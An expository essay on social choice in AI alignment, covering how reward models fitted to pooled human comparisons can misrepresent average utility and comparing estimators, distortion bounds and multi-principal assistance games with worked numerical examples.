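Aouad and colleagues give a small example in which a reward fitted to many people's judgments moves opposite to the population's average utility. Someone who wants to add utilities hopes that training a system to raise such a reward will also raise average utility.

Suppose an assistant can switch to a new style of answer. 70 per cent of people would gain 1 from the switch, and the other 30 per cent would lose 4. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so a utilitarian would keep the old style. If everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, a person who gains 1 picks the new style 73.1 per cent of the time, and a person who loses 4 picks it 1.8 per cent of the time. Across the population, the new style wins about 51.7 per cent of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those comparisons scores the new style about 0.07 higher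 than the old one, so training pushes the assistant towards the new style.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the new style would also win 51.7 per cent of the time if everybody gained 0.07 from it, and then the switch would be an improvement. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that two populations can have the same win rates and different average utilities whenever the curve from utility gaps to choice probabilities isn't a straight line.

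The logistic curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards both ends, so making a large loss larger barely changes how often people choose each option. If the minority's loss grew from 4 to 100, the average would fall to −29.3, but the new style would still win 51.2 per cent of comparisons. If we instead divide everyone's utilities by ten, the new style wins only 48.8 per cent and the fitted reward has the right sign, because the curve is nearly straight over such small gaps. Smaller gaps also make choices more erratic, so the average is easier to recover from people who choose erratically than from people who choose consistently.

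### Less weight for decisive people

Aouad and colleagues also analyze standard fitting across many pairs of answers. In their setting, each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the feature differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward then points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's utilities. A person's weight is the average over pairs of p(1 − p), the variance of her choice, where p is her chance of picking the first answer. This variance peaks at 1/4 when she is equally likely to pick either answer and approaches zero as she becomes certain, so the people with the most decisive preferences get the least weight.

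Their further claim that, in the limit, fitting ignores the people who care most is too strong. Even a very decisive person meets some pairs she finds close, and her weight falls no faster than her utilities grow. Suppose Ana's utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1 across the pairs, and Ben's have a standard deviation of 4. Ben gets about 44 per cent of Ana's weight, so his preferences count for about 1.8 times as much as hers instead of 4 times. However much stronger his preferences became, they would always count for less than twice as much as hers. The minority in the two-type example isn't ignored either, since without it the new style would win 73 per cent of comparisons.

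In this setting, pooled fitting lies between a plain sum of utilities and variance normalisation, both of which people have openly defended. It approximates the plain sum when everyone's utility gaps are small, because all the weights are then close to 1/4. It approximates variance normalisation when everyone chooses very consistently, because each person's weight is then inversely proportional to the spread of her utilities. A developer can therefore partly normalise people's utilities without deciding to, to an extent that depends on how consistently people choose.

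### Pooled fitting as a Borda count

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that rewards fitted to pooled comparisons rank answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating a rival drawn from the same pool. Their result doesn't assume that utilities take any particular form. Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

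A short proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any reward to any answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must equal its actual average win rate. If the prediction were too low, a slightly higher reward for that answer would fit the data better. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted chance of beating each rival, so the answer with the higher average win rate must have the higher reward.

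If the choice curve were a straight line, the Borda count would rank answers by average utility, because averaging over people and averaging over rivals would both preserve the order. With a curved line, the ranking can also depend on which rivals each answer faces. Suppose half the population ranks three answers a, b, c from best to worst, 40 per cent ranks them b, c, a, and 10 per cent ranks them c, a, b. People prefer a to b by 60 to 40, but b beats c 90 per cent of the time, whereas a beats c only half the time. If a and b are equally common among the answers drawn for comparison, the same preferences produce a fitted reward that puts b above a when c makes up more than a fifth of those answers, and a above b when c is rarer than that.

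According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours answers that are widely acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. They also report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which replaces the Borda count with the Copeland score. A 51 per cent majority then counts the same as a 99 per cent one, which discards any information the win rates held about how much people care.

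### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose changing only the loss. The standard loss depends on the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. Their sign estimator instead picks the rewards that most often put two answers in the same order as the recorded choice. Because the number of matches changes in jumps, in practice they train with a smooth approximation that they sharpen as training proceeds.

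The method ranks answers correctly by average utility if people's preferences are symmetric, meaning that each departure from the average is as common as the opposite departure. Two answers with the same average utility then each win half of their comparisons with each other. Raising one answer's utility by the same amount for everyone makes everyone more likely to choose it, so an answer wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when its average utility is higher. For example, if half the people get 3 more units of utility from one answer than from another, and the other half get 2 fewer, the first answer's average utility is 0.5 higher and it wins 53.6 per cent of the comparisons.

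Standard fitting can still misestimate the average weights. Suppose an answer has two features, and half the population gives them weights of 2 and −1 while the other half gives them 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so the fitted reward should give the second feature no weight. But if the feature differences are independent and have the same normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the second group is less decisive and has more influence on the fit. The fitted reward then gives the second feature about 23 per cent as much weight as the first. With enough data, the sign estimator would give it none. That estimator's error shrinks with roughly the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many.

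The sign estimator doesn't solve the example with the new style of answer. The population in that example is lopsided, with 70 per cent of people 1.5 above the average and 30 per cent 3.5 below it. Because the new style wins 51.7 per cent of comparisons, the sign estimator ranks it higher too. The estimator removes an error that standard fitting adds, but it can't recover information missing from the choices.

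Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers, they asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer the first. They fitted a utility function to each persona's probabilities, treated those functions as the truth, and generated choices from them. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights was 63° with standard fitting and 41° with the sign estimator. Standard fitting ranked about 12 per cent of pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 8 per cent for the sign estimator. The gap widened when the researchers moved the personas' preferences further apart. In the most divided population, the shares were 18.2 per cent for standard fitting and 11.2 per cent for the sign estimator.

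The improvement is encouraging because these personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, but an angle of 41° is still a large error. The test also measures each persona's stakes by how extreme GPT-4o-mini's probabilities were. A persona whose survey answers made it predictable would therefore seem to care a great deal even if it didn't, and the test couldn't correct for this.

### How much average utility a method can lose

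Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the model it produces. A distortion of 1 means the method loses nothing, and a distortion of 2 means people might get only half of the achievable average utility.

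Each person in the model has utilities between 0 and 1, and picks y over y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), where the reliability β is the same for everyone. People choose almost at random when β is close to zero, and almost always pick the answer they prefer when β is very large, even if their preference is slight. If β is log 99, or about 4.6, a person choosing between answers with utilities 0 and 1 picks the worse one 1 per cent of the time.

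When each person makes a single comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 for β = 4.6. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose choices reveal nothing. Suppose 2.3 per cent of people get utility 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets nothing from a and 0.01 from each of the others. With these sizes, a wins half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. A developer who sees only even splits can do no better than guess, and with many answers the guess will almost always miss a. But a has an average utility of 0.0229, against 0.0098 for the rest, which is 2.34 times as much.

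Nash learning, which looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats, achieves exactly this bound. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse.

| Method | No limit on changing the original model | Model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 for large β (2.34 at β = 4.6) | The same |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, and at most of order β² (5.5 at β = 4.6) | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no bound at all if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently |

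The exponential loss arises when answers are compared mostly with a rival that the trained model can hardly ever give. Take β = 4.6 again, and suppose that 96 per cent of people get utility 1 from answer c, 0.22 from a and 0 from b. The other 4 per cent get 1 from b and 0 from a and c. Against c, a wins 4.6 per cent of the time and b wins 4.9 per cent, so if nearly all the comparisons involve c, b gets a higher reward than a. Suppose also that the original model almost never gives answer c, and that the developer requires the trained model to stay close to the original. Training can then only shift the model between a and b, so it shifts towards b, even though average utility is 0.04 for b and 0.21 for a. People who compare the two directly choose a 70 per cent of the time.

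This failure can occur only when the compared answers come from a very different mix than the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes are the same, and many developers collect comparisons between their own model's answers. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't measure how much a typical system loses.

The ratio also depends on where each person's zero lies, but the ranking by total utility does not. In the population with the uninformative choices, suppose everyone in the majority gets 0.5 more utility whichever answer the assistant gives. Their choices stay the same, and so does the difference in average utility between a and the other answers, but the ratio falls from 2.34 to 1.03. A distortion bound therefore requires more comparability between people than a utilitarian needs to choose the best answer.

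### Different answers for different groups

The bounds above apply to an assistant that treats everyone alike, but a developer often knows something about the user from account settings or earlier conversations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use such information in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* to protect each group in a list the developer draws up beforehand. If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could run Nash learning on each. But a user may be a beginner, a doctor and a night-shift worker at once, and 20 overlapping groups can produce about a million combinations.

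Their algorithm uses one comparison per person to learn a single model that takes a user's group memberships into account. With enough data, the model achieves the same optimal bound in every group at once, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of comparisons the algorithm needs grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest one. A group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite answer that the model is free to give. Knowing the groups doesn't improve the worst case when membership is unrelated to what people want.

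Brodkey and colleagues tried this with people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare by the ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Serving groups separately removes some conflicts of interest because fewer people have to share an answer. But the developer still averages utilities across the people in each group. Averaging coffee ratings treats a point on one drinker's scale as equal to a point on another's.

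### What richer questions would identify

Asking people the same question twice can distinguish populations that look identical in single comparisons. In the population with the 70 and 30 per cent groups, 37 per cent of people would pick the new style both times. If everyone gained 0.07, only 27 per cent would, although the new style wins 51.7 per cent of single comparisons in both cases. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that repeated questions reveal how much of the disagreement is persistent, and that letting people abstain reveals how many of the recorded choices came from people whose answer was neither yes nor no. Anonymous forced choices reveal only which way the population leans. The result assumes that people answer afresh each time, because someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it will look more decisive than she is.

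Halpern and colleagues report that two different comparisons from each person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed in the population, provided utilities are weighted sums of features and some mild conditions hold. A developer could then pursue aims other than average utility. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the Nash product, with zero as the fallback, is higher for the first answer (2 × 2 versus 3 × 1). One comparison per person wouldn't be enough, because an even split can come from indifference or from strong opposing preferences.

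A third option is to show people three answers and ask for the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) models utilities as varying across choices according to a joint normal distribution, and proves that pairwise comparisons aren't enough to tell which answers tend to appeal together. Suppose people split evenly between each pair of answers a, b and c. If the three utilities are unrelated, each answer is the favourite a third of the time. If a and b are near-copies that always appeal together, c is the favourite half the time. The three-way question distinguishes these cases even though their pairwise results are identical.

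Multiplying each person's utilities by a different positive number would leave each person's favourite unchanged, so their choices don't rule out such rescaling. Only the assumption that utilities follow a normal distribution rules it out.

Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, which can show how strongly people prefer an option when the choice alone does not. If people decide faster when they care more, a developer could estimate the stakes from response times, but she would have to assume that the same response time indicates the same stakes for fast and slow readers.

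### The same noise for everyone

Suppose a developer asks each person enough questions to learn their choice probabilities exactly. She can then convert each person's probabilities into utility gaps before averaging, so she no longer has to pool choices and the problem of the curved line disappears. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of this, in which a planner represents each person's preferences separately and then adds them with explicit weights. Even this method needs a common unit, which it gets by assuming that everyone's choices follow the same logistic curve.

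To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose the minority in the first example has its own reliability β, while the majority's stays at 1. The minority still loses 4 from the new style. The developer assumes a reliability of 1 for everyone.

| Minority's true β | How often the minority picks the new style | Loss the developer infers | Average she infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 8 | −1.7 |
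| 1 | 1.8% | 4 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 2 | +0.1 |
| 0.25 | 26.9% | 1 | +0.4 |

The true average is −0.5 in every row. When the minority's choices are less than about 58 per cent as reliable as the majority's, the developer infers that the new style is an improvement, even though she has measured every choice probability perfectly. She recovers only β times utility for each person, and more comparisons cannot separate the two.

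Groups could easily differ in how consistently they choose. People who judge answers in their second language, or on a phone during a commute, will choose less consistently than people at a desk. A pharmacist will notice a wrong dose every time and a patient will often miss it, so the pharmacist will appear to have more at stake even though the patient is the one who takes the drug. People could also exploit the method by answering with perfect consistency, which would make them appear to care enormously. Wojtowicz and colleagues guard against exaggeration in one of their procedures by counting only which way each person would decide each question, but this discards the intensities again.

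All the methods above that estimate or bound average utility from Bradley–Terry choices make some version of this assumption. Aouad and colleagues give everyone's choices the same random noise, Gölz and colleagues use one β for the whole population, and Brodkey and colleagues list a common β among their formal assumptions. Each method therefore treats two people as having equal stakes if they would pick the better answer equally often. This resembles Edgeworth's proposal to count just-perceivable increments of happiness, and a utilitarian might defend it in the same way. But unit comparability is a decision about how to compare people. The theorems show what follows from it, and the choices that developers collect provide no evidence for it.

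The sign estimator does not need equal noise if reliability is unrelated to what people want. If careless judges are as common among people above the average as among those below it, two options with equal average utility still split choices evenly. The method then relies on comparing utility between people through its symmetry assumption. In the population where half gain 3 and half lose 2, we could describe the second half as losing 4 and choosing half as reliably. Their choices would be the same, but the average would be −0.5 instead of 0.5, and the population would no longer be symmetric in the way the method needs to recover the average.

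A developer could try to measure reliability with an anchor, a question on which she assumes everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose the majority picks an answer that corrects a certain mistake 90 per cent of the time, and the minority picks it 63 per cent of the time. If the correction is worth the same to everyone, the minority's choices are a quarter as reliable, and multiplying its inferred loss by four restores the average of −0.5. The correction serves as the common unit, much like the virtual commodity Caradonna and Raines describe. If the minority simply cares less about that kind of mistake, this adjustment exaggerates its losses fourfold.

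## Why models of one principal and of many principals agree

Suppose a developer has settled on a common unit and a weight for each person, whether by an anchor, a normalisation or plain decree. The group's welfare is then a single number for each outcome,

u₀(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

and nothing in u₀ shows whether it came from n people or from one.

The same holds under uncertainty, provided everyone accepts the same probabilities. Write E[u | π] for the expected utility when an AI follows policy π. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

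w₁E[u₁ | π] + … + wₙE[uₙ | π] = E[u₀ | π]

for every policy. An AI that maximises the group's weighted total therefore behaves exactly like an AI serving one principal whose utility is u₀. Any theorem proved for one principal with an arbitrary reward function carries over to the group without further work.

A theorem about a special class of rewards applies to a group only if the sum of its members' rewards is also in that class. If Ana's comfort peaks sharply at 18 degrees and Ben's at 24, their sum has two peaks, so a theorem about single-peaked rewards doesn't apply to it. In the linear models common in alignment research, the sum is always linear too. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each person's utility by a list of weights on an answer's features. The weighted average of those lists describes the group, so the best model for the group is the one that would be best for a single person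 with that average list.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a one-principal model now known as the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a, a′; θ), which depends on the state s, their actions a and a′, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and learns about θ from what the human does.

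In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. After seeing two staples, the robot should act as if θ were 1/6, the average of the remaining values. Making 90 staples then has an expected reward of 75, compared with 50 for making 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot acting alone after the human's demonstration should maximise the reward for the average θ under its updated beliefs.

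*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to N humans with private rewards R₁ to R_N. The robot maximises R* = W(R₁, …, R_N), where W is a social welfare function, which is the sum in most of the paper's analysis. If the robot is unsure of people's rewards, it should maximise the expected value of W. This is the one-human result with R* in place of R.

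Suppose Ana cares only about paperclips and Ben only about staples, and their utilities have weights θ and 1 − θ. The weighted sum is θp + (1 − θ)q, the same reward as in the one-human case. A robot with an average θ of 1/6 therefore makes 90 staples in both cases. This is a sensible guess about one human's taste, but with two humans it leaves Ana with nothing.

The results about how humans behave don't carry over to the group, because no human in it has u₀ as her own goal. In the one-human game, the human gains by teaching the robot. If θ is 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02 to her and making one item of each kind is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while the mixed pair would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. So she gives up 0.02 to inform the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) builds on this cooperation. The human chooses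 actions partly to inform the robot, the robot interprets them accordingly, and the game has an exact solution when one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

With two humans, the same trusting interpretation encourages exaggeration. Suppose Ana's θ is 0.6, Ben's is 0.4, and the robot adds the rewards they report. If both are honest, it makes 50 of each item, worth 50 to each person. If Ana claims that her θ is 1, the robot makes 90 paperclips. Ana then gets 54 and Ben 36, so the total falls from 100 to 90. If the robot served only Ana, it would make 90 paperclips even if she were honest, so she would have no reason to lie.

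Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard to show that this problem is general. Roughly speaking, everyone has a best strategy regardless of what the others do only if the robot limits the possible outcomes to two, lets one person choose, or picks at random between procedures of those kinds. In a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) propose collecting demonstrations in settings where people receive the results of their own choices. When three people vote on three options, the share of possible utilities that allow manipulation falls from a third to a ninth if each voter also receives the option she votes for and cares about it as much as about the robot's choice.

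Many theorems concern only the robot, or assume that the human and robot act as a team, and these transfer to the case of many principals. For instance, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) turns a centralised version of the game into an optimisation problem and proves the key property for every human preference θ in a given set. The proof still holds if θ is the weighted sum of a family's preferences, as long as that sum is in the set.

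### Hypotheses in the place of people

When the robot averages over θ, it is already adding up different utility functions. Its expected reward is the sum over hypotheses θ of P(θ) · R(x; θ), which has the same form as u₀, with probabilities as weights and possible Anas as members of the group. So the robot needs a common unit for the utilities of those possible Anas.

Suppose the robot thinks Ana is equally likely to value a staple three times as much as a paperclip or a third as much. Each hypothesis determines all her choices, including those between lotteries, but not the unit of her utility. The table gives the expected reward on three scales, each consistent with both hypotheses.

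| Scale used for both hypotheses | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples | Robot makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paperclip plus one staple is worth 1 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 50 of each |
| One paperclip is worth 1 | 90 | 133 | 150 | 90 staples |
| One staple is worth 1 | 150 | 133 | 90 | 90 paperclips |

The top row is the scale in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, where θ and 1 − θ add up to 1 whatever θ is. Fickinger and colleagues likewise make each person's utilities add up to 1 in a version of their game where people choose from a list of options. The one-principal example thus normalises across hypotheses the same way the many-principal model normalises across people.

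If we replace the two hypotheses with two people, one who values a staple at three paperclips and one who values it at a third of a paperclip, the numbers in the table stay the same but are now the two people's average utilities. The choice of scale stops mattering once Ana has shown the robot which hypothesis is true. With two people, the robot still needs a common unit to average their utilities, even if it knows both utility functions perfectly.

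### Changing the representation

When utilities are cardinal and comparable, both models support four conclusions: an AI should never choose an option if there is an available alternative that everyone it serves prefers; there is a best option; averages of utility settle trade-offs; and an AI that is unsure of its objective should maximise expected reward. If the utilities contain less information, some of these conclusions fail only for the group, some also fail for one person, and one holds regardless.

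The table is an original analysis. Entries without a source in the discussion below it follow from the definitions. "Both" means that the conclusion holds for one principal and for many, and "one" means that it holds only for one. The set of options is finite, and a best option is at least as good as each alternative in pairwise comparison. In the last column, each person has a set of utility functions, as Sartre's student does, and the weights between people are unrestricted.

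| Conclusion | Comparable cardinal utility | Cardinal utility, no comparability | Rankings only | Incomplete preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never choose what everyone ranks lower | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| A best option exists | Both | One | One | Neither |
| Averages settle trade-offs | Both | One | Neither | One, in some cases |
| Maximise expected reward when unsure of the objective | Both, if the unit also covers hypotheses | Neither | Neither | Neither |

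The rule against choosing an option when everyone prefers the same alternative depends only on which options each person prefers, not how strongly. Maximizing a sum of utilities with positive weights follows this rule, and rescaling people's utilities or replacing them with rankings doesn't change which preferences they share. With incomplete preferences, the rule applies whenever everyone definitely prefers the alternative. It never rules out every option, because preferences that everyone shares can't form a cycle. But the rule is much stronger for one principal. If she has a complete ranking, the AI must choose her favourite, whereas if Ana and Ben have different favourites, it may choose either. The rule also concerns what to aim for, and a fitted reward can violate it even with one person, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's example.

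The two models first differ over whether a best option exists. With comparable utilities, the option with the highest sum is best for the group. Without comparability, Ana still has a favourite, but Sen showed that the group's comparison of two options can use only who prefers which. Majority preferences can cycle, which leaves the group without a best option. The models agree again when preferences are incomplete, because one person with two unranked options has no best option either.

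One person's advantage shrinks if the AI may randomise, because there are infinitely many lotteries. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries can leave no best policy, and that adding a consistency condition guarantees one. For example, someone might want some chance of a surprise, but as small a chance as possible. She prefers 1 per cent to none, 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, and so on without end. Her preferences violate the independence axiom, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents them.

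Averages need cardinal numbers on a shared scale. Ana's utilities are on one scale, so averaging over her medical questions and her letters makes sense, but averaging her utilities with Ben's requires choosing a normalisation first. With only rankings, even Ana's average is meaningless, because a ranking doesn't show how much she prefers one option to another. If her preferences are incomplete and represented by several utility functions, an average settles a trade-off if all of those functions agree on it. For a group, agreement under every possible set of weights is the same as unanimity, so averaging adds nothing unless someone first limits the weights.

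Expected reward needs a common unit across hypotheses even when there is only one principal, so it fails sooner than averaging does. An AI that knows only rankings might instead look for the answer that Ana most probably prefers. Suppose it gives a one-in-three chance to each of the rankings in the cycle of brief, thorough and cautious answers. Whichever answer it picks, she prefers another with probability 2/3. Uncertainty about one person's ranking can thus produce the same cycle as three people with known rankings. If her preferences may also be incomplete, each hypothesis supplies a set of utility functions, which makes a common unit no easier to find.

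### When principals have different beliefs

The reduction to u₀ used the same probabilities for everyone. If Ana and Ben assign different probabilities, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is generally not the expected value of any single utility under any single set of beliefs, even though each utility is still a scalar.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, considered people who satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, under which a person's choices reveal both her probabilities and her utilities. He asked whether the group could also satisfy the axioms while respecting unanimous preferences. Under weak Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, only dictatorial rules meet both requirements, and under a strong Pareto condition no rule does. Without the restrictions there can be exceptions, the familiar one being when people share the same beliefs. *When is it (im)possible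 to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar impossibility for broader kinds of preference, even when the group's preferences can treat people's beliefs flexibly.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what an AI would have to do to respect such preferences over time. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between two people. Each gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Ana is 90 per cent sure the cake is red and Ben is 90 per cent sure it is green. The robot could promise the whole cake to Ana if it is red and to Ben if it is green. Each would then expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. An even split would give each 20, so both prefer the promise.

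No fixed weights produce that promise. Whatever the cake's colour, a robot with fixed weights splits it if Ana's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives her all of it if her share is above 2/3. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal by the principals' own beliefs exactly when the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability they assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become proportional to 0.9 and 0.1, and Ana gets the whole cake. If two people have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant, as it does with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

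The group still resembles one principal, though an odd one. Critch and Russell show that the robot's policy is optimal for a single decision maker who thinks a hidden coin has settled which of two worlds she is in. In one, Ana's beliefs and utility are correct, and in the other Ben's are. The starting weights are the coin's probabilities, and she updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation. Theorems about one decision maker under uncertainty therefore still apply to the robot. But the probabilities no longer describe what anybody believes, because they also encode how much each person counts.

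A good reason to hesitate before building such a robot is that the promise yields a total utility of 30 whatever colour the cake turns out to be, while an even split would have yielded 40. Each person expects 27 only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour. A planner who adds utilities using any single probability for red would split the cake, even though both people prefer the promise. Critch and Russell's main argument for the promise is that people who disagree may agree to share an AI on these terms, when otherwise each might build their own.

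Some economists respond by limiting which unanimous preferences count. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) applies the unanimity requirement only to acts about which people's beliefs agree, and discusses a weakness that Mongin and Pivato found in such restrictions. Suppose that in a three-horse race, Ana knows that horse 2 can't win, Ben knows that horse 1 can't, and each thinks the other two horses are equally likely to win. Both give horse 3 an even chance, so they agree that betting on it is as good as betting against it. If they pooled what they know, they would be certain that horse 3 will win.

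Sharing a range of probabilities isn't enough either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who both think the probability of some event is between 20 and 80 per cent. To put numbers on this, suppose one of them would expect to gain 1 from a reform at the low end of the range and lose 3 at the high end, while the other would expect to lose 3 at the low end and gain 1 at the high end. Neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform at every probability in the range, so on a principle like Kurata and Nakamura's, the group must not do so either. Yet the reform lowers their average expected utility by 1 at every probability in the range.

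### When principals have different time preferences

A household robot may serve one partner who wants results today and another who is happy to wait. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that the sum of their utilities does not have the form that reinforcement learning normally assumes.

Each partner's utility for a future can satisfy the usual equation for a Markov reward r and a discount γ. Adding the two partners' equations gives

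u₁ + u₂ = (r₁ + r₂) + γ₁u₁(h) + γ₂u₂(h),

where h is what happens after the current step. Unless γ₁ = γ₂, we can't in general rewrite the last two terms as a single discount times u₁(h) + u₂(h). Harsanyi's theorem still supplies a scalar utility for whole histories. But theorems that assume a Markov reward don't carry over from the partners to the household.

Pitis illustrates the problem with one person who has two aims. A day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth of its value for each day of delay. Viewed from today, with the aims counted equally, playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, playing once and then working forever 3.20, and playing twice and then working forever 3.18. So she plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. If she counts the aims equally again each day, she faces the same comparison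 and plays again, so she ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

To follow the best plan, she has to multiply each aim's weight by its discount each day. On the second day, play has weight 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so she works. An AI can do the same by storing one extra number for each aim, and an ordinary Markov reward then suffices. One principal with two aims needs this repair as much as two principals do, so the failure comes from combining different discounts, not from the number of people.

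The repair has a drawback if the aims belong to different people. The weight of the patient aim relative to the impatient one grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 a day, or about 357-fold after ten days. The impatient partner accepts this today because the distant future hardly matters to him yet, but he may object when it arrives. Pitis proposes "historical discounting", which blends the inherited weights with fresh ones at every step, so the original plan gradually has less influence. The robot then sometimes departs from what the partners first agreed, but it takes some account of their later preferences.

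## Whether that agreement is evidence about values

Suppose an assistant can't tell which of two answers Ana wants. It considers them equally likely, and the one she wants is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If it answers immediately, the expected reward is 0.5. If it asks her first, the expected reward is 1 minus a penalty for asking, so it should ask when the penalty is below 0.5. The calculation is the same if the assistant serves both Ana and Ben, and the 1 and 0 are weighted totals for the two of them. One-principal and many-principal models therefore both imply that an AI should ask whenever the expected gain from the reply exceeds the penalty for asking. Philosophers and biologists have argued since the 1960s about when this kind of agreement between models is evidence.

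### Levins and his critics

A faithful model of a natural population might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, and biologists could neither solve the equations nor make sense of a solution. They use simple models instead, and have to find out whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, suggested treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they lead to similar results, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that the shared result is unlikely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

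One of his examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct environments and from one with a continuous range of them. In both models he looked for the best possible population and left out genetics, so he added a third model that specified a gene with two variants, and the claim still held.

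Levins also described two models that agree because they share a questionable assumption. In a standard equation for population growth, a higher growth rate r leads to a smaller average population, and another biologist had found the same in a system of many predators and prey. In both models, r speeds up the growth of a small population and the crash of one that has grown too large. The second effect was unintended and may not occur in real species. The result can reverse if we add a constant rate p of loss to other causes. The population in the simple equation then settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the number the environment can support, so a higher r gives a larger population.

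Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that the method can't do what Levins claimed. As Weisberg (2005) explains in *Robustness Analysis*, they reasoned that if we know at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if we know they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence. Simplified models are always false in some respect, so the method seems to fail where biologists need it. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, still held that an inference is more reliable when several models jointly support it. He denied that the method replaces observation, which guides the choice of the shared core and later tests its predictions.

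Weisberg worked out a more careful version of the method, using the Volterra principle. According to this principle, a pesticide that harms both predators and prey will increase the number of prey relative to predators. In the simplest model, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls. It also falls in models where the environment can support only so many prey, and in models where predators can eat only so much.

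After finding the common result, the modeller has to identify the structure that produces it in every model. Here, the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the deaths of predators mostly control the number of prey. The modeller can then state the conditional that, other things being equal, if a system has this structure, the pesticide will favour the prey. Weisberg holds that the agreement identifies this conditional but doesn't confirm it. Ecologists believe it because they have separate evidence that equations of this kind can represent populations. To apply it to a particular pair of species, they also need evidence that the pair has this structure.

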